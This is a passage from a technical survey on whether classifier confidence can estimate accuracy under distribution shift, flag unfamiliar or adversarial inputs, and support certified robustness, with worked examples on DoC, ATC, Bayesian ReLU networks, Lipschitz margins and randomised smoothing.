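Every method was somewhat inaccurate on the new subpopulations. For the similar Living-17 dataset, Garg and colleagues fitted a line for DoC on familiar subpopulations and tested it on new ones. This only reduced the error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, while ATC had an error of 10.22 points without using any labelled shifted data. DoC was also inaccurate for the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested on unseen ImageNet subtypes, estimating 79.9% accuracy when the true figure was 60.7%.

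Estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample gives a sense of how large these errors are. If a classifier's accuracy is 0.80, labelling $n$ randomly chosen inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/n}$, and the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times that. On the natural ImageNet shifts, average confidence had an error of 6.02 points, about what 28 labels would give, and the best form of thresholding had an error of 0.80 points, about what 1,600 labels would give. On the new subpopulations, ten labels would have been about as accurate as the best method in the table and far more accurate than average confidence.

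### Why a threshold can carry over

A simple case shows how ATC can succeed when the other two estimators fail. Suppose 80% of a hospital's X-rays come from a fixed machine and 20% from a portable one. The classifier is right on every fixed-machine image, with an average confidence of 0.97. It is right on only half of the portable images, with an average confidence of 0.75, and it is less confident on every portable image than on any fixed-machine image. Source accuracy is 0.90, so ATC sets its threshold to leave 10% of all images below it. That 10% is half of the portable images, though not necessarily the half the classifier gets wrong.

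At a new hospital, 60% of the X-rays come from portable machines. If the images otherwise resemble the old ones, accuracy is 0.70. Half of the portable images, or 30% of the total, again fall below the threshold, so ATC also gives 0.70. Average confidence falls only from 0.926 to 0.838, so DoC gives 0.812.

Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a two-class problem with two features. One feature always indicates the right class, while the other usually does in the source data but may be wrong more often in the shifted data. For a linear classifier that relies partly on the second feature, ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy as the number of inputs grows, however often that feature is wrong. If the distribution of the reliable feature changes too, the guarantee can fail and ATC can overestimate accuracy, much as it would if the new hospital's portable machines also produced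 worse images.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that an estimator must rely on some assumption about the shift. The argument grants the estimator more than any hospital would have, namely complete knowledge of the source data, including labels, and of the distribution of the shifted inputs. It lacks only $p_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a shifted input. Accuracy depends on exactly that:

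$$a_T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\big[\,p_T(\hat y(x) \mid x)\,\big].$$

If the assumption about the shift leaves only one possible $p_T(y \mid x)$, this formula gives the accuracy of any classifier.

Suppose two versions of $p_T(y \mid x)$ both fit the assumption and all the information available to the estimator, but differ on some inputs that do occur. In a two-class problem, we can construct a classifier that predicts, for each of these inputs, the class that is less likely under version 1 than under version 2. Its accuracy is lower under version 1. The estimator uses the same information in both cases, so it returns the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them. Collecting more unlabelled inputs cannot help, because the argument already assumes their distribution is known.

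The proof allows for any classifier, so it does not rule out a correct estimate for a particular one. Two versions of the labels may happen to give that classifier the same accuracy.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an extreme example in which random corruption alters the labels but the input distribution stays the same. If a classifier is right on every source input and the corruption changes 20% of the labels, its accuracy drops to 0.80. All three estimates stay the same because the distribution of confidences does not change.

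The conflict also arises between two ordinary assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Garg and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two overlapping bell curves, and it also appears in a hospital example with only two kinds of X-ray.

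Suppose half of the source patients are ill. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, and the classifier predicts illness whenever there is a shadow. Its source accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. A shadow appears on 60% of all source X-rays, but on only 36% of those at a new hospital.

- Under covariate shift, a shadow still means a 75% chance of illness, and no shadow an 87.5% chance of health, as in the source data. Accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.83.
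- Under label shift, shadows are as common as before among ill patients and among healthy ones. A total of 36% then implies that 10% of the patients are ill. Accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72.

The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, but the classifier's accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. If the classifier is calibrated on the source data, its confidence is 0.75 on X-rays with a shadow and 0.875 on those without, so its average confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Average confidence and DoC both give an accuracy estimate of 0.83, which is correct under covariate shift but 11 points too high under label shift.

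Garg and colleagues go too far in stating that the two assumptions give different accuracies for every classifier in their bell-curve example. If the curves have the same width and the source classes are equally common, a classifier that divides the curves at the midpoint between them has the same accuracy under both assumptions. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs.

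Reweighting the labelled source data to resemble the new data can give a better estimate if we know which assumption holds. The weights are $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ for source inputs under covariate shift and $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ for source labels under label shift. For the X-rays, this reproduces the figures of 0.83 and 0.72. The covariate weights are hard to estimate for photographs, which vary in far more ways than the presence of a shadow. A reweighting method based on confidence had an error of 6.50 points on the natural ImageNet shifts after temperature scaling, slightly worse than average confidence.

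Similar limits apply to classifiers that output a set of possible classes instead of a single class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, when both the inputs and their relation to the labels may have changed, a user must either measure how often these sets contain the true class or justify a claimed rate with an additional assumption.

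### Other estimators for images and text

One alternative uses disagreement between models instead of confidence. The simplest version trains the same network twice with different random choices and uses the share of shifted inputs on which the two copies disagree as the estimated error rate. This misses inputs on which both copies make the same mistake. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the estimates were off by 6.23 points on natural ImageNet shifts and 17.87 on Amazon reviews, where average confidence after scaling was off by 2.38.

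*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) tries to prevent this. Chen, Liu and colleagues train a group of checking models on the labelled source data and mark each shifted input on which the group mostly disagrees with the original classifier. They give each marked input a provisional label that differs from the classifier's answer, retrain the group with these labels, and repeat. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs left unmarked at the end. On iWildCam, one of their datasets, they report an estimation error at least 70% lower than existing methods.

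Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their estimate without any explicit assumption about the shifted data. The bound is consistent with the impossibility result because the proof requires the checking models to meet two conditions on that data. They must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right, and where the classifier is wrong, they must either find the right answer or disagree among themselves. Chen and colleagues argue that groups of neural networks readily meet these conditions, but a user can't confirm this without labels for the new data.

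Maaz and colleagues tested ATC with six scores on tweets labelled by emotion, tweets labelled by emoji and questions from bank customers. They prove that all six scores give the same estimate when there are two classes. With more classes the differences were small, and they recommend plain confidence because it is the quickest to compute. On the emotion data with all six classes, ATC with confidence had a mean error of 1.33 points, compared with 2.97 for DoC. DoC was best in only 8 of the 75 comparisons on the banking questions and in none on the other datasets. However, the validation and test sets in each test came from the same dataset, so these results are weak evidence about shifted text.

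Recent comparisons also support thresholding. On the corrupted images that Kalita and Singh made from CIFAR-10, ATC with confidence had a mean absolute error of 0.049, compared with 0.091 for average confidence. ATC's error rose to 0.124 when they replaced confidence with their consistency score. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies the threshold to a different score. It combines the predictions of two models into substitute labels and uses these to score each of the classifier's predictions. The estimated error rate is the share of scores below the threshold.

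If the hospital can label a few of the new X-rays, it no longer has to rely on an assumption about the shift. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the outputs of several classifiers. They model how the outputs are distributed within each true class, infer the probable labels of the unlabelled examples, and compute accuracy or other measures from these labels. On average across their tests, the estimation error was 5.1 times lower than with the labelled examples alone. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so the labelled X-rays must come from the new hospital.

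### One model's accuracy and a ranking of models

Close estimates of each model's accuracy can still rank the models incorrectly. In the table, models X and Y have the same accuracy and the same average confidence on source data.

| Model | Source accuracy | Source average confidence | Shifted average confidence | DoC estimate | True shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
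| Y | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Neither estimate is off by more than 0.10, and either could be useful as a warning that accuracy has fallen. But both rank Y above X, as average confidence does, even though X is more robust by 10 points. Estimation errors cancel in a comparison only if they are similar for both models, and here Y stays more confident than X when it is wrong.

Neither of the main studies tested for this. Garg and colleagues varied the data while holding the model fixed, and Guillory and colleagues fitted a separate line for each network. Separate lines are useful for monitoring, but they allow the same fall in confidence to mean a different loss of accuracy for each network, so the fall is not a common scale for comparing them. The differences in robustness that matter can also be small. Among highly accurate ImageNet models, the largest effective robustness that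 Taori and colleagues cite was 2.1 points, about the same as the error of ATC with confidence on natural ImageNet shifts.

DoC and ATC may still rank a varied set of models well, because both start from source accuracy, which alone often predicts accuracy on shifted data closely. A good ranking would therefore not show that confidence helped.

Using DoC as a score would also reward changes that don't make a model more robust. An engineer could remove the fall in confidence by setting a very high temperature, and DoC would then indicate no loss of accuracy, however much the shift had reduced it.

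## Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, where high confidence can be a fault

Estimators such as DoC treat higher confidence as a sign of higher accuracy, which makes sense only if the inputs belong to classes the model knows. An animal classifier shown house numbers should be completely undecided, with a confidence of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose 30% of a batch is house numbers, the rest is animals, and a ten-class classifier is right on 90% of the animals. If it is well calibrated on the animals and completely undecided on the house numbers, its average confidence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If its average confidence on the house numbers is 0.80 instead, the overall average is 0.87. The second classifier is worse despite its higher average confidence, and both get 63% of the batch right.

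### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network is an affine function, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, with one affine function in each.

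Hein and colleagues prove that such a network becomes almost certain about nearly any input if one multiplies the input by a large enough number. For almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

and the probability of that class approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The proof follows the input along a straight line as $\alpha$ increases. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that last region, the logit of class $j$ is $\alpha\, v_j \cdot x + a_j$, where $v_j$ holds the weights for that class and $a_j$ is its constant. If $k$ is the class whose logit grows fastest, then

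$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}}.$$

Every exponent in the sum goes to minus infinity, so the sum goes to zero and confidence goes to 1.

In the table's example, the logits for cat, dog and bird are $0.5\alpha + 1$, $0.4\alpha + 3$ and $0.1\alpha + 2$.

| $\alpha$ | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
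| 1 | 1.5, 3.4, 2.1 | dog | 0.703 |
| 10 | 6, 7, 3 | dog | 0.721 |
| 30 | 16, 15, 5 | cat | 0.731 |
| 50 | 26, 23, 7 | cat | 0.953 |
| 100 | 51, 43, 12 | cat | 0.9997 |

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, because two logits growing at the same rate could split the probability. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes the rare inputs for which the logits of two classes with different weights tie for the fastest growth.

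Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. With a temperature of 10, confidence in the example is only 0.68 at $\alpha = 100$, but it exceeds 0.999 at $\alpha = 1{,}000$. The effect also depends on how the network computes its logits. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of functions that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. Far from the training data, all the logits therefore approach zero and confidence approaches $1/K$.

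Pixel values have a maximum, so multiplying a photograph by 1,000 does not produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. So they tested images of random noise, looking for the smallest scaling factor that gave a confidence of 99.9%. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%.

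They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained with their own method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). In ACET, half of each training batch consists of noise images. An algorithm searches near each one for the image on which the network is most confident, and training then lowers the network's confidence on that image. The results cover MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

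| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Still above 95%, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Still above 95%, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Ordinary networks were therefore over-confident on valid images too, although these images were artificial and few users would submit them. ACET helped much more on noise than on photographs, where its effect was less consistent. It reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but left it at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training data.

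### Ways to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain and averages its predictions over many plausible settings of them. If these settings disagree about an unfamiliar input, the average is less confident than any one of them might be. For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues approximate the probability of one class far from the training data by

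$$p(\alpha x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, u \cdot x}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, v(\alpha x)}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $u$ holds the weights of the last region and $v$ is the variance of the logit across the plausible settings. The numerator grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The variance grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so its square root also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The fraction therefore approaches a constant, and confidence levels off below 1.

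Kristiadi and colleagues tested three Bayesian variants that can be added to a trained network. The last-layer variant treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The diagonal variant covers all layers but ignores dependence between weights, while the Kronecker-factored variant includes some of it. The table gives average confidence, in percent, on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000.

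| Training data | Standard network | Last layer | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 1 |

The last-layer variant was the best of the three on both CIFAR datasets, but it had almost no effect on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the variance it assigned to the weights may have been too small there.

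They also tried the variants on an MNIST network trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. Its average confidence was 27.9% on pictures of clothing but 99.9% on the far-away noise, so learning to be unsure about one kind of unfamiliar input evidently did not protect it against another. The Kronecker-factored variant reduced its confidence on the noise to 49.8%.

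Confidence that levels off below 1 can still be considerably too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add a source of variance that grows in proportion to $\alpha^3$. The denominator then grows faster than the numerator, so the fraction shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the probability approaches 1/2. They prove that, under their approximations, confidence approaches $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$.

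Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtain the same limit by estimating how typical an input is. They fit one density $q_{\text{in}}$ to the training images and another, $q_{\text{out}}$, to a broad collection of other images, and then mix the network's probabilities with uniform ones:

$$\hat p_j(x) = \frac{p_j(x)\, q_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

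The number $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs and is set to 1. Suppose a ten-class network gives an input a confidence of 0.99. If the input is 100 times as likely under $q_{\text{in}}$ as under $q_{\text{out}}$, the mixture has a confidence of 0.98. If it is 100 times as likely under $q_{\text{out}}$ as under $q_{\text{in}}$, the confidence is 0.11. The predicted class is the same in both cases, so the change in confidence doesn't affect accuracy.

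### Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is not enough

A classifier that gives every class a probability of $1/K$ on every input has the lowest possible, and therefore best, average confidence on unfamiliar data, but it is useless because its confidence on familiar data is just as low. Papers on unfamiliar inputs therefore usually also report average confidence on familiar data and a detection score. The detection score is commonly an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. The uniform classifier has a detection AUROC of 0.5.

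Average confidence alone can also make ordinary networks look better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than they are. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network had an average confidence of 0.570 on house numbers, compared with 0.800 for their CIFAR-10 network, but its detection AUROC was lower, at 0.710 compared with 0.850. The CIFAR-100 network was generally less confident, even on its own test images, where its average was 0.751, compared with 0.949 for the CIFAR-10 network.

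The same problem arises when comparing methods on one dataset. Kristiadi and colleagues tested MNIST networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Average confidence, digits | Average confidence, letters | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.2 | 82.3 | 89.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.5 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| Last layer | 98.4 | 70.2 | 92.0 |
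| Diagonal | 84.5 | 54.5 | 87.7 |
| Kronecker-factored | 92.9 | 58.7 | 89.6 |

The diagonal variant had the lowest average confidence on letters but was the worst at telling letters from digits. The last-layer variant was the best at telling them apart, although its average confidence on letters was almost 16 points higher. The difference between average confidence on digits and on letters didn't identify the best detector either, since the Kronecker-factored variant had the largest difference, 34 points, but came second in detection.

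Temperature scaling raised the network's average confidence on letters by 5 points but left it nearly as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A ranking by average confidence would show this as a marked deterioration.

The follow-up by Kristiadi and colleagues contains an even clearer case. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on images of house numbers, using a different detection score. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, where lower is better.

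| Method | Average confidence, CIFAR-100 | Average confidence, house numbers | House numbers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 81.3 | 53.5 | 78.9% |
| Bayesian network with added variance, tuned on noise | 62.8 | 34.9 | 79.7% |
| Ensemble of networks | 80.2 | 44.7 | 65.5% |

The Bayesian network with added variance had an average confidence on house numbers 18.6 points lower than the standard network's. Slightly more house-number images still passed the threshold, because its confidence on familiar images was lower by almost the same amount. The added variance accounts for only part of the difference, since a Bayesian network without it already averaged 42.6 on house numbers. The network with added variance was 76.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, so its average confidence there was about 14 points too low. The ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, was much better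 at detection even though it was more confident on house numbers. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that tuning the added variance on noise improved detection on some other datasets but worsened calibration on familiar data.

### The worst case near an unfamiliar input

An average can also hide a few very confident mistakes. For a ten-class model, an average of 0.2 could mean a confidence of 0.2 on every unfamiliar input, or a confidence of 1 on one input in nine and 0.1, the minimum possible, on the rest.

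Somebody who can choose the inputs can find noise images that a network classifies with high confidence. Meinke and Hein started from 200 noise images per dataset and used an optimisation algorithm to look for the image with the highest confidence within a certain distance of each. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's confidence separated the original noise from photographs with an AUROC of 0.968. After the search, the AUROC was 0.000, so every altered noise image had higher confidence than practically every photograph. For a network trained with outlier exposure, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.000.

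Meinke and Hein counted the search as successful when an altered image's confidence exceeded the median for familiar images. On all five datasets they tried, it succeeded on every noise image for the ordinary network and for outlier exposure. It succeeded on at most 3.5% for ACET, which includes such a search in its training, and on none for the mixture described above. But this comparison favours the mixture, because they searched only the areas where they had already proved that its confidence stays within 10% of $1/K$. The proof covers the surroundings of these noise images and does not apply to house numbers or handwritten letters.

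Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise images without searching near them for inputs that raised its confidence. The network's average confidence on noise was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. This result was misleading, because a search near the noise images found inputs with an average confidence of 0.985.

### How an attack can raise confidence

An attack on a familiar image starts by lowering the logit margin between the true class and a wrong one. If the attack continues after the prediction changes, the margin in favour of the wrong class keeps growing, and so does confidence.

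If a two-class linear classifier gives an image a margin of 3 in favour of the true class, an attacker can reduce that margin most by moving every pixel value by the maximum allowed change, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction hurts the true class. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, this reduces the margin by $\varepsilon S$, where $S$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $S$ is about 300 if the weights have an average absolute value of about 0.1.

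| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Margin for the true class | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | right | 0.953 |
| 2/255 | 0.6 | right | 0.656 |
| 4/255 | −1.7 | wrong | 0.846 |
| 8/255 | −6.4 | wrong | 0.998 |

A weak attack therefore lowers confidence, while a strong one can raise it above its original level. Someone who saw only the 0.998 confidence might think the attacked image was easier to classify than the original.

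Kalita and Singh measured this effect by treating low confidence as a sign that an image had been attacked. At an attack budget of 2/255, the AUROC was 0.370, which is worse than chance. At 8/255 it was 0.023, so the attacked image had higher confidence than the clean one in about 98% of pairs. Reversing the rule, so that very high confidence is suspicious, would give an AUROC of 0.977 against the same attack. But an attacker who knew the rule could stop earlier, once the prediction was wrong and the confidence looked typical. The reversed rule would also miss many corrupted images, because confidence tends to fall on them.

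Hein and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on clean images and 1.000 on attacked ones, and the AUROC for detecting the attack was 0.034. DoC would add the rise in average confidence to the network's clean accuracy of 0.911 and estimate an accuracy of 0.962 under attack, so a monitor based on it would report an improvement.

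Although ACET does not train on attacked photographs, it reduced the network's average confidence on them to 0.633. The AUROC was only 0.512, no better than guessing. ACET performed better on house numbers, with an average confidence of 0.369 and an AUROC of 0.778.

Measures that count high confidence as a success for the attacker can also mislead. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, a software platform for testing attacks and defences, include the average confidence of the adversarial class:

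$$\mathrm{ACAC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j p_j(x_i'),$$

where $x_1', \dots, x_n'$ are the altered images that the model misclassifies. Because this average leaves out failed attacks, it can't measure the strength of an attack by itself. An attack that fools a model on 10 images out of 100 with a confidence of 0.99 scores higher than one that fools it on 90 with a confidence of 0.90.

### Robust models are often less confident

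Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, is the main practical way to make it resist attacks. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained models were considerably less over-confident, even on clean images. The CIFAR-10 networks that Sehwag and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Ranking networks by high average confidence would often put an ordinary network above its more robust counterpart.

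The linear classifier suggests why adversarial training lowers confidence. Ordinary training can reduce its loss on the image above by enlarging all the weights, because the margin is positive. Adversarial training instead uses the margin after the attack, $3 - \varepsilon S$, which is −6.4 at a budget of 8/255. Doubling the weights would change this to −12.8 and increase the loss. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights unless it can find a way to classify the image correctly under attack. Smaller weights also lower confidence on clean images. Deep networks are more complicated, and Grabinski and colleagues also found that design choices such as the activation function and the type of pooling strongly affect confidence.

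Ranking by low average confidence would not work either. An engineer can lower an undefended network's average by raising the softmax temperature, and every attack that changed a prediction before will still change it. Adversarial training also lowers confidence, but as a side effect of changing how the network responds to altered images, and a low average can occur with or without that change. Guaranteeing that a prediction will survive an attack requires both the margin and a bound on how fast it can fall as the input changes.

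### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

An attacker may also target confidence alone. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, alter images without changing any predicted class. Their attack lowers confidence on images the network classifies correctly and raises it on images it gets wrong. In one ImageNet experiment, accuracy stayed at 76.01% while the confidence estimates became much worse. With a strong enough attack, the network was more confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

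This attack doesn't change accuracy, and it may not change average confidence either. Suppose a network is right on 76% of its inputs, with a mean confidence of 0.85 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong, for an overall average of 0.778. If the attack changes the two means to 0.75 and 0.867, accuracy is still 76% and average confidence is still 0.778. But a hospital that accepted the network's most confident diagnoses and sent the rest to a doctor would now accept a larger share of the errors.

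## When a confidence margin does guarantee robustness

The strongest argument for basing a robustness score on confidence is that high confidence guarantees a large logit margin, which can guarantee robustness. The logit margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two highest softmax probabilities. If confidence $c$ is above 0.5, the runner-up has a probability of at most $1-c$, so the margin is at least $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. If we also know how quickly the logits change with the input, a large margin guarantees that no small change to the input alters the prediction.

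### How far the logits must move

Suppose a change to the input moves the logit of each class $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j + \Delta_j$. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model originally predicts and $\gamma$ its margin. If the prediction changes to class $j$, then $z_j + \Delta_j$ is at least $z_{\hat y} + \Delta_{\hat y}$, and so

$$\gamma \le z_{\hat y} - z_j \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_{\hat y}^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

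The first step holds because the margin is the lead over the closest competing class, and the third because $(a-b)^2$ is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$. A prediction can therefore change only if the margin is at most $\sqrt 2$ times $\|\Delta\|_2$, the length of the change in the logits (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Kalita and Singh prove this inequality for any classifier and show that no constant smaller than $\sqrt 2$ would work.

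The first photograph has logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a margin of 2, so its logits must move by at least $2/\sqrt 2 = 1.41$ before the prediction can change. Lowering the cat logit by 1 and raising the dog logit by 1 moves them by exactly this distance and produces a tie. Adding 10 to all three logits moves them much further, by 17.3, but leaves every probability the same.

### From the logits to the input

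An attacker changes the input and can move the logits only through the network. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits this effect: moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the logits by more than $Ld$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine this limit with the margin. No change $\delta$ to the input can alter the prediction if

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

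The distance on the right is called a certified radius. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.9, which means a margin of 2.20, and $L$ is 10. The radius is then 0.155. Doubling the logits raises confidence to 0.988 but doubles both the margin and $L$, so the radius stays the same. The table compares this model with two others.

| Model | Confidence | Margin | $L$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
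| Original | 0.900 | 2.20 | 10 | 0.155 |
| Original with doubled logits | 0.988 | 4.39 | 20 | 0.155 |
| More sensitive to the input | 0.900 | 2.20 | 100 | 0.016 |
| Less confident and less sensitive | 0.700 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.599 |

The least confident model has the largest radius. Confidence measures how far ahead the predicted class is, but not how much an attacker can reduce that lead with a perturbation of a given size.

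Within one network, $L$ is the same for every input, so a larger margin always gives a larger radius, and with two classes, so does higher confidence. Margins are also comparable across networks designed to share the same $L$. Even then, average confidence is a poor summary of the radii, because confidence near 1 changes very little as the radius grows. With two classes and an $L$ of 10, raising confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the radius from 0.32 to 0.49.

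A radius of 0.155 is small. A change of this length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by less than one brightness step (1/255). Changing every value by 2/255, the smallest attack budget in the previous section, gives a change of length 0.43.

The main practical difficulty is finding $L$. Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiply these factors together. The product is a valid bound, but it can be very loose, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For an ordinary network, their bound was about 40 times the sensitivity they estimated from the largest gradients they could find, and the certified radii were too small by a similar factor.

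Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore also train networks to have large certified radii. During training, they add $\sqrt 2\, r L$ to every logit except that of the true class, where $r$ is the desired radius. The true class then has the largest logit only if its original margin exceeds $\sqrt 2\, r L$. Multiplying all the logits no longer helps an image whose margin is too small, because $L$ grows by the same factor. If $r$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant classifier.

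Other scores measure sensitivity without this loose bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposes CLEVER, which estimates the network's sensitivity with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. CLEVER doesn't guarantee robustness, because its estimate can be too low, which would make the radius too large. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) bases its score on an upper bound for how far a model's predictions can diverge within a given region.

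### A guarantee from the margin alone

Kalita and Singh avoid $L$ by measuring how far the logits move on a sample of images. Their rule covers the same six mild operations as their stability score. For each of $n$ unlabelled images, they apply all six and record $\sqrt 2$ times the largest movement of the logits. If $\beta$ is the failure rate they are willing to accept, the threshold is the $m$-th smallest of these values, where

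$$m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil.$$

With 99 images and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. The rule certifies a new image if its margin is above the threshold. By the flip inequality, an operation can overturn a certified prediction only if it moves the logits further than the threshold allows. If the new images come from the same source as the sample, this happens for at most 5% of them. In all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs, the failure rate stayed within the chosen limit.

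Changing the scale of the logits doesn't affect the result, because it changes the margins and the threshold by the same factor. However, the guarantee covers only the six operations and may fail if the data shift. The 5% is a share of all images, not of the certified ones, so if the rule certified only a tenth of the images, up to half of those could still change class.

### Votes under noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain length, and does so by replacing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times and record which class the original network predicts each time. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the most votes. If that class has a vote share of $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change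 shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a noise level of 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof considers the network that would be easiest to attack among all those with the observed vote shares. With two classes, this network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by a distance $d$ towards that boundary reduces the winner's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, the share falls from 0.90 to 0.75 at a distance of 0.3, to 0.53 at 0.6 and to 0.50 at 0.64. In every other network with the same vote shares, the winner keeps its majority up to at least the same distance, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.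 Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

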